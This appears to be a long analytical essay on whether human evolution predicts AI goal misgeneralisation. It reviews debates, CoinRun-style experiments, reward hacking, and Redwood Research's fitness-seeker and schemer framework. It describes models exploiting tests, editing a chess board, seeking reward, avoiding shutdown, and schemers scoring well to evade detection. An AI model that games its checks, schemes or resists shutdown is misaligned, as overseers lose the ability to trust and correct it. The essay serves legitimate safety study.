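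Selection in the ordinary sense does occur when developers train many systems at once. In population-based training, they replace the worst networks with copies of the best and slightly change the copies' training settings. They can also train agents in a shared environment, where each agent's success depends on what the others do. If developers score each agent separately, they may favour one that succeeds by harming the rest, like the bullying hen in a crowded cage. Scoring the group would give the agents a shared interest, as a single-cell bottleneck does for genes. But it could also reward them for jointly deceiving whoever assigns the score.

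Suppressing harmful systems also selects for systems that evade suppression. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* describes an arms race in which the damage done by drivers favours genes that block them, which in turn favours drivers that still work despite the blocking. Developers who discard every system that fails a safety test, and copy those that pass, will favour both systems that behave well and harmful systems that the test cannot detect. Developers may be at a disadvantage compared with the genome, because a suppressor gene spreads if it reduces the harm, without any need to detect the driver or understand how it works, whereas a developer has to notice the harm before acting on it.

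## Explaining the outcome after it is known

Everyone who draws a lesson about AI from human evolution already knows how humans turned out, so a writer can choose which facts about humans to count after seeing which ones suit the argument. A writer can also cite the outcome as support for a claim that the opposite outcome would have supported just as well. These problems are separate from the just-so stories that Gould and Lewontin attacked, because they would remain even if biologists had a well-tested explanation of every human desire.

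### Conservation of expected evidence

An observation can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if a different observation would have lowered it. Yudkowsky named this rule "conservation of expected evidence" in 2007. A detective who treats a suspect's nervousness as a sign of guilt must treat calmness as at least a slight sign of innocence. If she would also have treated calmness as a sign of guilt, because practised liars stay calm, she cannot learn anything about the suspect's guilt from their manner.

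The rule follows from the definition of probability. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The probability of H before looking is therefore the average of the two values it could take after looking, weighted by the chance of each outcome. In the earlier example, the human outcome had a probability of 0.9 if gaps are the rule for general planners and 0.6 if they are not. With H at 50 per cent beforehand, that outcome had a 75 per cent chance overall, and seeing it raised the probability of H to 60 per cent. Finding that humans did aim at fitness would have lowered it to 20 per cent. The weighted average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 per cent, the probability of H before looking.

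Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suggested in an online discussion that if humans had cared only about maximising their fitness, we should probably be more worried that AI systems will behave dangerously in new situations. He admitted that the argument felt a little sophistic and that he was not sure he endorsed it. The argument is still appealing, because if people treated friendship and other people's lives purely as means of spreading their genes, they would be an example of an optimising process producing ruthless maximisers.

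Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will be dangerous at 30 per cent. They think there was a one in four chance that humans would care only about their genetic fitness, and that this outcome would have raised their estimate to 40 per cent. Learning that humans care about other things must then lower it to about 27 per cent. Mowshowitz holds the opposite view, that we would have been less worried if humans had been devoted to their genetic fitness. Either view is consistent, but nobody can consistently treat both outcomes as reasons to raise the same estimate.

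Much of the confusion comes from switching between the hypothesis that a trained system's goal will differ from its training objective and the hypothesis that the system will cause a catastrophe. If humans pursued only fitness, that would be evidence against the first hypothesis, but it might also be evidence that a system whose goal matched its training objective would pursue it ruthlessly. Actual human behaviour could therefore make a mismatch more probable and a catastrophe less probable. A writer who cites humans as evidence of danger needs to explain why a system with a different goal would be worse than one that faithfully maximises a flawed score.

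### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel that the worry does not depend on the example of human evolution. Training rewards certain behaviour in some situations, which does not determine what a system will do in others. For example, if developers train a system to be truthful on questions whose answers they know, they may get a system that is truthful in general or one that tells the truth only when they can check.

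Shah applies the same reasoning to our ancestors. A creature that aimed at fitness would have done well in their environment, but so would one that wanted to fill the universe with its DNA, or one that wanted as much sex as possible with fertile partners. The selection pressures did not determine which of these would evolve, and in practice people do not maximise anything.

Shah thinks the human example adds very little for someone who accepts this abstract argument, because they already expect that training may produce an unintended goal. He thinks it might have one use, as evidence against the belief that the simplest goal consistent with training will always be the one the developers wanted. He also suspects that some writers use the analogy mainly because their readers naturally think of training as optimising for a goal. He disagrees with those who infer from it that training will probably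 produce an unintended goal.

This seems right about the human example, but the abstract argument is also limited. It shows that several goals can fit the same training but doesn't show how often a system will learn the wrong one. That depends on which goals the system learns most easily, and human evolution is a poor guide to this because genes and gradient descent build minds so differently.

### Four choices that decide the lesson

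Anyone who draws a lesson from human evolution has to choose an objective, a learner, a time period and a measure of success. The objective might be inclusive fitness, the spread of human genes in general, or whatever the brain's reward circuitry reinforces. The learner might be the species or one person.

The choice of period matters mainly for people who judge the outcome by counting descendants. Yudkowsky dates the human break with fitness to a late burst of technology that included contraception, rather than to the start of farming. If the test is instead what people aim at, there was no break, because foragers did not aim at fitness either.

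Three writers have made these choices differently and reached different verdicts.

| | Soares | Cannell | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Inclusive fitness | Copies of the genes that define the species | Avoiding the violence that selection punished |
| Learner | Individual people | The species | Individual people |
| Period | Any, including imagined futures | The last 10,000 years or so | From ancestral conditions to modern weapons |
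| Yardstick | What people would give up for fitness | Population size | How reliably people avoid killing |
| Verdict | Failure | Success | Moderately reassuring |

Soares reached his verdict in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Garfinkel wrote about violence, a narrower subject than Soares's or Cannell's. He reasoned that people who committed random violence often failed to pass on their genes, since others killed them or drove them out. Violence sometimes helped people pass on their genes, though, and by high estimates there was about one killing for every four of our ancestors. As a result, most people find it very hard to murder anyone and will often give up a lot to avoid it.

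Garfinkel gave this outcome a B minus. Strong incentives can still overcome the aversion to killing, and a small minority of people hardly feel it. The aversion also weakens as the method of killing becomes less like anything our ancestors used, so people find it easier to kill with a drone than with a rock. Shah thought even "moderately reassuring" was too generous, unless AI systems train in situations like those early humans faced, with similar senses and some kind of body.

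Garfinkel's use of the human case has an advantage over most others because he described outcomes that would have changed his grade. He would have been more worried if the aversion to killing had not extended to modern weapons at all, or if people had avoided killing only for practical reasons. He would have been more reassured if people never killed for abstract causes.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, treat a person's upbringing as the training and reach a more optimistic conclusion. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too, so in this case "You do get what you train for." But they chose an example in which upbringing works, and a pessimist could just as easily cite the many children of devout parents who leave their religion.

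This freedom weakens any verdict as evidence. With the same probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent, a writer who fixes one reading in advance and finds failure can move from even odds to 60 per cent confidence that gaps are the rule. If the writer instead tries four independent readings and reports any failure, at least one will turn up almost certainly if gaps are the rule and 97 per cent of the time if they are not, so finding one raises confidence only to about 51 per cent. Real readings overlap, so the loss would be smaller. An optimist who searches for a success has the same problem.

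### The observers and the apes

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduces its main argument about AI goals with a parable in which two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, watch early apes on the savannah and try to predict how they will develop. The parable sets up the claim that nobody could have foreseen ice cream, and that nobody can foresee what goals a trained AI will have once it is powerful.

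According to an online supplement from If Anyone Builds It, the aliens would also have to predict that the apes' descendants would form societies and argue about morality, and how those arguments would go. The outcome of the arguments depends partly on which ideas spread most easily. For instance, Christians who believed that God made all people also felt obliged to send missionaries abroad, which helped the belief spread, and the aliens could not have learned this by watching apes.

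The parable is persuasive partly because readers know how the story ends and the writer decides what the aliens overlook. One reader of Yudkowsky's longer dialogue with the same two characters complained that Klurl's suggestions in it are right by coincidence. The reader wrote a parody in which someone fears that a random device will next produce the number 8,888,888,888. His friend gives silly reasons why it won't, and then it does, but the fear was not sensible just because the friend argued badly against it.

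A defender answered that Klurl never claims to know what will happen and only objects when Trapaucius rules things out. This is a fair reading of the dialogue, but if the aliens should have said "we don't know", the human case supports caution about AI but not Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

#### What a fair forecast could have got right

Whether human desires were predictable depends on how much detail the forecast has to include. An alien could have listed food, sex and children as likely desires. It could also have noticed that apes mate without any thought of offspring, and predicted that if their descendants ever learned to separate sex from pregnancy, many of them would do so. The alien would not have needed any knowledge of chemistry to predict contraception in this way. But it could hardly have predicted that humans would prefer frozen ice cream to melted ice cream.

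The alien could also have ruled out some outcomes. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that most evolved species would probably not choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home. An observer of early apes could have correctly predicted this about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept that some forecasts about evolved minds are possible. They think a future full of happy, free people is as narrow a target for AI as the stones are for aliens, although developers at least try to train for something like that future.

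Biologists have occasionally made forecasts of this kind about real animals. In lectures in the 1970s, Richard Alexander predicted that a mammal with ant-like colonies would be a burrowing tropical rodent that fed on large underground tubers. A listener told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat, and in 1981 Jennifer Jarvis reported that naked mole-rats do live in colonies with a single breeding female. The prediction was impressive, but people are much less likely to remember similar predictions that failed.

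Hindsight also affects which preferences seem strange. One critic of the book argued that evolution gives animals normal preferences, since people like ice cream and nobody likes jet fuel. A reader objected that we call ice cream normal only because people like it. The critic then improved the argument by comparing the outcome with what our ancestors ate, which an observer could have known beforehand. Our ancestors ate sweet berries, the critic said, so a taste for ice cream is slightly odd, but a species that spent its whole life eating as much sugar as it could survive would be alien.

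A forecast can miss many details and still be good enough. In the longer dialogue, Trapaucius complains that Klurl's doubts would also apply to planets, which might obey a million laws other than gravity. Klurl answers that planets follow an exact law that has no equally simple alternative. One reader pointed out that Newton's law of gravity is only approximately right, yet it was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Similarly, developers might not need to predict everything an AI will want, as long as they can predict whether it will keep following instructions.

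For human genes, however, one detail mattered a great deal. An alien who predicted that people would enjoy sex, but not that they would enjoy it just as much when they could not conceive, would have been badly wrong about modern birth rates. The parable is therefore good evidence that the details of a mind are hard to foresee, though only weak evidence that its general character is. This is more worrying for AI if human safety would depend on a detail of the AI's goals.

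### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote their essay partly in answer to people who think the company's work will destroy the world. They think the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book should yield testable predictions about current systems, since it concerns current training methods. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they write that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs is "functionally unfalsifiable".

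Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues find the same fault in this argument. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is implausible without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave well, and afterwards said their theory had always allowed for it.

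Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by current models as evidence of "alien drives". Their examples include blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They can give bad behaviour more weight than good without violating conservation of expected evidence. Suppose a chatbot with alien drives would behave well in 95 per cent of tests and one without them in 99 per cent. Starting from even odds, a good result lowers the probability of alien drives only to 49 per cent, while a bad one raises it to 83 per cent. But each good result must still count as some evidence against alien drives, and many independent ones would add up.

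Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is typically human, since people blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" fits the evidence better. But their theory has the same weakness they criticise. People have done almost everything that can be described in words, so hardly anything a language model writes could be evidence against it.

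#### Replies from the book's defenders

One defender argues that a prediction is falsifiable only relative to a rival prediction. For example, two people watching a fire near a dog may both expect the fire to grow, while only one expects it to kill the dog. No observation before the end can favor one view over the other, so the pessimist's view is no harder to test than the optimist's. Critics reply that some theories are compatible with any observation, such as the theory that the sky may or may not be green. Great confidence in a claim is hard to justify when the claim is hard to check, even though it may be true.

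This dispute is older than the 2025 book. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes a similar charge against Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the discussion of that piece, a defender concedes that Bostrom's case would have been more impressive if he had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered a different reviewer by separating the book's argument from its analogy to evolution. The book's online material gives the example of developers training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and any of these could lead it to paint the barn. The example does not mention evolution, so refuting the analogy does not refute the example. Harms adds that one short book should not leave a newcomer as pessimistic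 as its authors.

Harms also makes some predictions about systems that people can observe. He does not expect current models to think much about taking over the world in their written reasoning, because training does not reward such thoughts. He does expect them to look for small ways to gain resources or avoid being shut down, but he already knew of a few such cases, so this is only partly a forecast. He expects the first spontaneous thoughts of a takeover to sound well-meant, such as a wish to help everyone instead of one user.

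The best reply to the charge combines Harms's point with another defender's account of the book's structure. On this account, evolution supports only the claim that training and preferences have a complicated relationship. The book then adds that some of the resulting faults are hard to detect, some are hard to correct, and some will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time or built other AIs. Researchers can test the first two claims on existing models. They cannot yet test the third, and the book's near-certainty depends heavily on it.

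### Using the human case without hindsight

A writer can avoid most of these problems by choosing the mapping before looking at the results, making a measurable prediction, and stating what would count against it. Shah suggested studying language models, because researchers know far more about how these models were trained than about the conditions in which humans evolved. Researchers can also train a model further in an artificial ancestral environment, then move it to a different environment.

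Shah's example of truthfulness could become such a test. Researchers would train 20 models by rewarding true answers to questions that human raters can check. This training represents natural selection among our ancestors. The researchers would then ask questions that the raters cannot check, which represent the modern world. The researchers would know the answers, and would first confirm that the models know them too. They might count a gap whenever a model's rate of false answers is at least 10 percentage points higher on these questions than on equally hard ones that raters can check.

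An advocate of the analogy who thinks gaps occur at least half the time should expect six or more of the 20 models to show one, because at a rate of one-half, five or fewer would show one only about 2 per cent of the time. A critic who puts the rate at one in ten should expect five or fewer, because six or more would show a gap only about 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the models are independent cases, so the researchers should not start all 20 from the same pretrained model.

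The result would apply directly only to models about as capable as those tested. Before seeing it, the advocate and the critic should therefore also write down whether they expect more capable models to show the gap more or less often. Otherwise, either could dismiss the result afterwards by saying the models were too weak to matter.

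## What trained AI systems pursue

The first experiments on what trained systems pursue used small game-playing agents. More recent ones use language models that understand a good deal about how developers train and test them. If the evolution analogy is right, both kinds of system should end up pursuing proxies for their training objective. The game-playing agents did, but some language models behave more as though they were pursuing the score itself, which would be like a person trying to maximise copies of their genes.

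### The goal misgeneralisation experiments

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun are the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues define it by behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, but its actions must fit some other goal instead. An agent that gets stuck in a corner does not meet this definition, because it is no longer acting capably. The system does not have to represent a goal internally.

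Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a language model. *CoinRun* reports a later replication in which the agent still collected the relocated coin in 59 per cent of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent pursued the coin, because the coin often lay on its route and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues found that their own CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

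Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to human desires. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered every key it could find did well. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

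The agent had come to pursue keys whether or not they were useful, much as humans pursue sweetness. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare their results to evolution, and suggest that agents learn proxies because a proxy is often simpler than the real goal or because the agent encounters it more often.

Some of these errors were easy to prevent. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. The remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents that always found the cheese in the top right corner during training learned to run there, and they kept relying on the location unless the cheese was scattered quite widely around that corner.

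A CoinRun agent may not have a single goal. One part of the network chooses moves, and another estimates how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies for getting the coin: "reach the wall" for the part that estimates reward, and "move right" for the part that chooses moves.

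#### Agents that could see their reward

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It usually trained alongside a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did much worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included its own past rewards, so it had information throughout that something was wrong. This is good evidence that the agent was not pursuing reward. The researchers did not set out to produce this failure, as they did with most of their other examples.

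In a second experiment, an agent on a 10-by-10 grid earned a reward for every tree it cut down. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to leave some. While the agent was bad at cutting, getting better always increased its reward. Once it was good at cutting, it removed nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers let regrowth fall to zero, the trees never recovered, so further learning could correct the habit only where the damage was reversible. The agent's skill had created the conditions in which its habits failed, as human inventions did for Byrnes's demigod Ev.

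The largest system in the study was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers showed it ten examples of the task without training it further. In each example, the model asked a user for two unknown numbers and then completed a sum. When given the sum 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

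None of these experiments is good evidence of how often a correct training objective produces the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. They suggest that, after training, researchers vary features that had stayed fixed and count how often a wrong goal appears. The game-playing agents also had no understanding of what was selecting them, which makes them more like our distant ancestors than a current language model.

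### Exploiting the score

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the term's synonyms and close relatives, but the two failures have opposite effects on the score. A model that hacks its reward by altering a test so that its faulty code passes gets full marks, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin because its goal has misgeneralised gets no reward. The survey argues that reward hacking has grown from a collection of separate bugs into a more general risk because large models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

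Brennan and colleagues review some of the evidence, including an experiment in which reasoning models that could not beat a chess program by ordinary play sometimes edited the board. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by exploiting the tests. The models learned to exploit them, and then behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks too.

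The second result is hard to explain with a simple account of learned goals. The programming tasks did not reward the wider misbehaviour, so it was a by-product in the biological sense. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who knowingly cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding the cheating also strengthened those other traits. In support of this, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it kept exploiting them but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same rewarded behaviour therefore led to different dispositions depending on what the training context implied about that behaviour.

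METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. For example, a model might solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 20 and fail 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if the evaluators accept the cheating, 50 per cent if they count it as failure, and 62.5 per cent if they exclude the tasks it cheated on.

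In August 2026 METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly by an interest in understanding the scorer. Brennan and colleagues caution that such observations do not establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

### Three motives for the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model to organise the possible explanations. In this model, training can strengthen or weaken a motive, and they use it to examine how far acting on a motive during training causes that motive to survive. An action earns a score, the score determines which motives training strengthens, and the surviving motives influence what the system does when people use it. That influence may then bring other things, such as money or power.

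AI systems that score well in training can have goals at different points along this chain. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected by training, or wants something close to that, such as reward. A schemer wants something beyond selection, usually power, and scores well in order to get it later. The remaining possibility is a mixture of proxies, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. The proxies are goals earlier in the chain, such as getting tests to pass or pleasing the user, that together happen to produce high scores.

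In the idealised case, all three produce the same behaviour in training and come apart only afterwards.

| Motive | In training | Offered control of its own reward | Given a chance to seize lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (a fitness-seeker) | Scores as well as it can | Sets its reward to the maximum | Takes it if this raises the reward for the current task |
| Later power (a schemer) | Scores as well as it can | Declines, to avoid exposure | Takes it if it expects to succeed |
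| Mixture of proxies | Scores as well as it can | Depends on the proxies | Probably carries on with its usual habits |

Most people resemble an AI that pursues a mixture of proxies. They want food, company, sex and status, which together used to lead to reproductive success. The few men who donate sperm as often as they can may be fitness-seekers. Human schemers are also rare. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that hardly anyone has as many children as possible in order to gain power for their values, though some ideological groups do something like it.

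Carlsmith also describes what large-scale human scheming could look like. Suppose intelligent aliens are watching the Earth and will destroy it in 300 years if they discover that people value anything above having children. They judge this only by birth rates. If people cared enough about the distant future, they might coordinate to keep birth rates high, and they would look to the aliens like a species devoted to reproduction. Carlsmith doubts that people would manage this, but the example shows that good scores can be weak evidence of what a system values.

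#### Which motive training favours

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives reasons why training might not produce a human-like mixture of goals. A fitness-seeker or a schemer has one goal that applies to every task, so training can reinforce it everywhere, while a set of proxies has to suit each kind of task. A schemer must also keep reasoning that scoring well is useful for its real goal. That reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might gradually disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks the score.

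These arguments depend on how easily a network learns each motive, which nobody has measured. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. For example, telling a model that it may exploit the tests could let a well-meaning model score nearly as well as one that cares only about reward, and training would then favour the second less strongly.

#### Telling the motives apart

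A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a model with a suitable mixture of proxy goals would all exploit a faulty test if this raised their score. Finding that a model does so is strong evidence that its developers failed to get what they intended, but almost no evidence about which motive it has. The motive greatly affects what the model will do next. A system that seeks reward has a reason to look for new ways of getting it as its abilities grow, while one that has only picked up a habit of writing the expected answer into its code probably does not.

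Redwood Research discusses an "honest test" for reward-seeking, in which developers give a system real control over its training process inside a sealed environment, truthfully tell it so, and watch what it does. A system that pursues only reward on its current task should maximize that reward, even if it expects the developers to retire it afterwards. But the system may not believe the developers, and training it to behave well in such tests may only teach it to disbelieve them more.

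Developers can also keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only for measurement. A model that scores well on the training checks and badly on the others is probably exploiting the training checks. Even this pattern does not identify the motive, since a schemer would also exploit those checks if honest work would lead training to replace its goals. Redwood Research sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but it warns that removing the noticeable cases may leave systems that care more about remaining in use than about today's reward. Such systems would be willing to give up reward to pass a test.

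### Whether score-seeking counts against the analogy

A system that aimed at its score would be a counterexample to the evolution analogy. It would still fail its designers, who wanted working code rather than a high score, but the problem would be the objective, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI that forces people to express approval.

If the same cheating comes from a mixture of proxies, it fits the analogy with human evolution well. The model would be pursuing something that correlated with reward in training, such as a line of output reporting that all tests have passed, and would keep pursuing it when no reward was available. So reward hacking doesn't count for or against the analogy unless there is some evidence of the model's motive.

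It is hard to say exactly what a score-seeker would aim at. Carlsmith distinguishes the thing that developers reward from the process that gives the reward. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might pursue the coins, the reward or gold objects in general. Redwood Research further divides the pursuit of reward. In simple reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to the rewards that come after it. Suppose an agent takes three actions and receives a reward of 4 after the second and 1 after the third. The third action gets credit only for the 1, so a system aiming to maximize the credit for its current action would ignore the 4 at that point, while a system aiming to maximize reward over the whole task would still count it. When the only reward comes at the end, as it often does for language models, the two systems behave identically.

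These distinctions make little difference to how well the analogy holds, because a system that pursued any of these quantities would have goals far closer to its training objective than human goals are to inclusive fitness.

### Selecting on humans for longer

Humans may have ended up with a mixture of proxies because selection on them was fairly lenient. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room a training process leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares a firm that dismisses anyone whose profits fall behind with one where employees can drink martinis at lunch. At the first firm, the employees who remain probably think about little except profit, or what their supervisors count as profit.

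Evolution seems to have left people a lot of slack, since they could have many more descendants than they do. Carlsmith suggests that if selection continued for much longer, it might produce creatures that pursue their inclusive fitness much more actively. On this view, human indifference to fitness belongs to an early stage of selection and might disappear after enough generations.

Longer selection could improve the proxies instead of giving people the goal itself. Which happens depends largely on how often conditions change. Suppose an invention such as the pill causes people who follow their evolved drives to have 5 per cent fewer children for 100 generations, until selection has adjusted the drives. People who plan everything around fitness always have 2 per cent fewer, because planning takes time and they make mistakes. If such an invention appears every 1,000 generations, people who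 follow their drives average 0.5 per cent fewer children, and planners become rarer. If one appears every 200 generations, that average rises to 2.5 per cent fewer, and planners gradually take over.

The variety of training tasks may play the same role for an AI system. In narrow training, a few habits can earn nearly all the available reward, but training on thousands of different tasks makes it more likely that one general aim, such as scoring well, does better than any collection of habits. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data, and he tentatively favours this because it would make the outcome easier to predict.

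Reducing slack removes only those goals that lower the system's reward during training. If coins are the only gold objects in training, an agent that wants all gold objects earns as much reward as one that wants only gold coins. Removing the broader goal would require training on other gold objects, such as a gold cupcake. Reducing slack also doesn't remove schemers or reward-seekers, because they score as well as any system can. The human outcome may therefore become a worse guide to AI systems as slack decreases. This isn't reassuring, because the systems that replace the human-like ones need not be any closer to what their designers intended.

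### Does direct evidence replace the analogy?

Some critics think that experiments on AI systems have made the evolution analogy redundant. One of them compares relying on the analogy to estimating the deaths in a particular war from the average of all wars. This is sensible without other information, but almost any facts about that war should outweigh the average. By the same reasoning, evolution may have been a fair guide in 2005 but should carry very little weight today.

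The critic also gives an example of an analogy with living things that failed. In 2015, it was natural to expect any AI that behaved intelligently to have obvious goals, because intelligent behaviour in animals always seems to come with them. Developers then built chatbots that could hold an intelligent conversation with little goal-directed behaviour of any kind.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that today's systems may not be representative of more capable ones. The short history of these experiments supports this reply. The agents of 2022 pursued proxies and lost reward, while many later failures involve models that gain reward by understanding how developers measure success. Someone extrapolating from CoinRun would not have expected this. The tree-cutting agent also showed no sign of a problem until it became good at cutting trees.

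Carlsmith explains why direct evidence about schemers may remain thin. Only a system that pursues goals and understands its own situation can scheme, so tests on simpler systems cannot settle whether more advanced ones will. Researchers can deliberately give a model a harmful long-term goal and study the results, but this does not show how often such goals arise on their own. A real schemer would also try not to be caught. Developers might build systems of roughly human ability without having found a schemer, and they would still have to use theoretical arguments to help decide how far to trust their tests.

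This reply does limit what current experiments can establish, but doubts about one kind of evidence don't add weight to another. The earlier formula for estimating how often gaps occur illustrates this. Suppose researchers test 20 current systems, find a gap in four, and count each system as a tenth of a case. The expected frequency of gaps in advanced AI is then 1.4/4, or 0.35, and adding human evolution as another tenth of a case raises it to 0.37. If current systems are a much poorer guide and count for only a hundredth of a case each, the estimate becomes 0.47, and adding human evolution raises it to 0.50. Most of the increase from 0.35 to 0.50 comes from giving less weight to the evidence about current AI. To give the human case more weight, someone would have to argue that it resembles advanced AI more closely than current AI does.

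People's aims keep changing as they talk to one another and reflect on their lives. Current AI systems do little of this, partly because their errors accumulate when they work for a long time. If later systems keep lasting memories and learn from each other, their aims could shift after developers have finished testing them. An experiment that trains a system to reach a coin, then moves the coin and records what the system does, cannot detect such a change.
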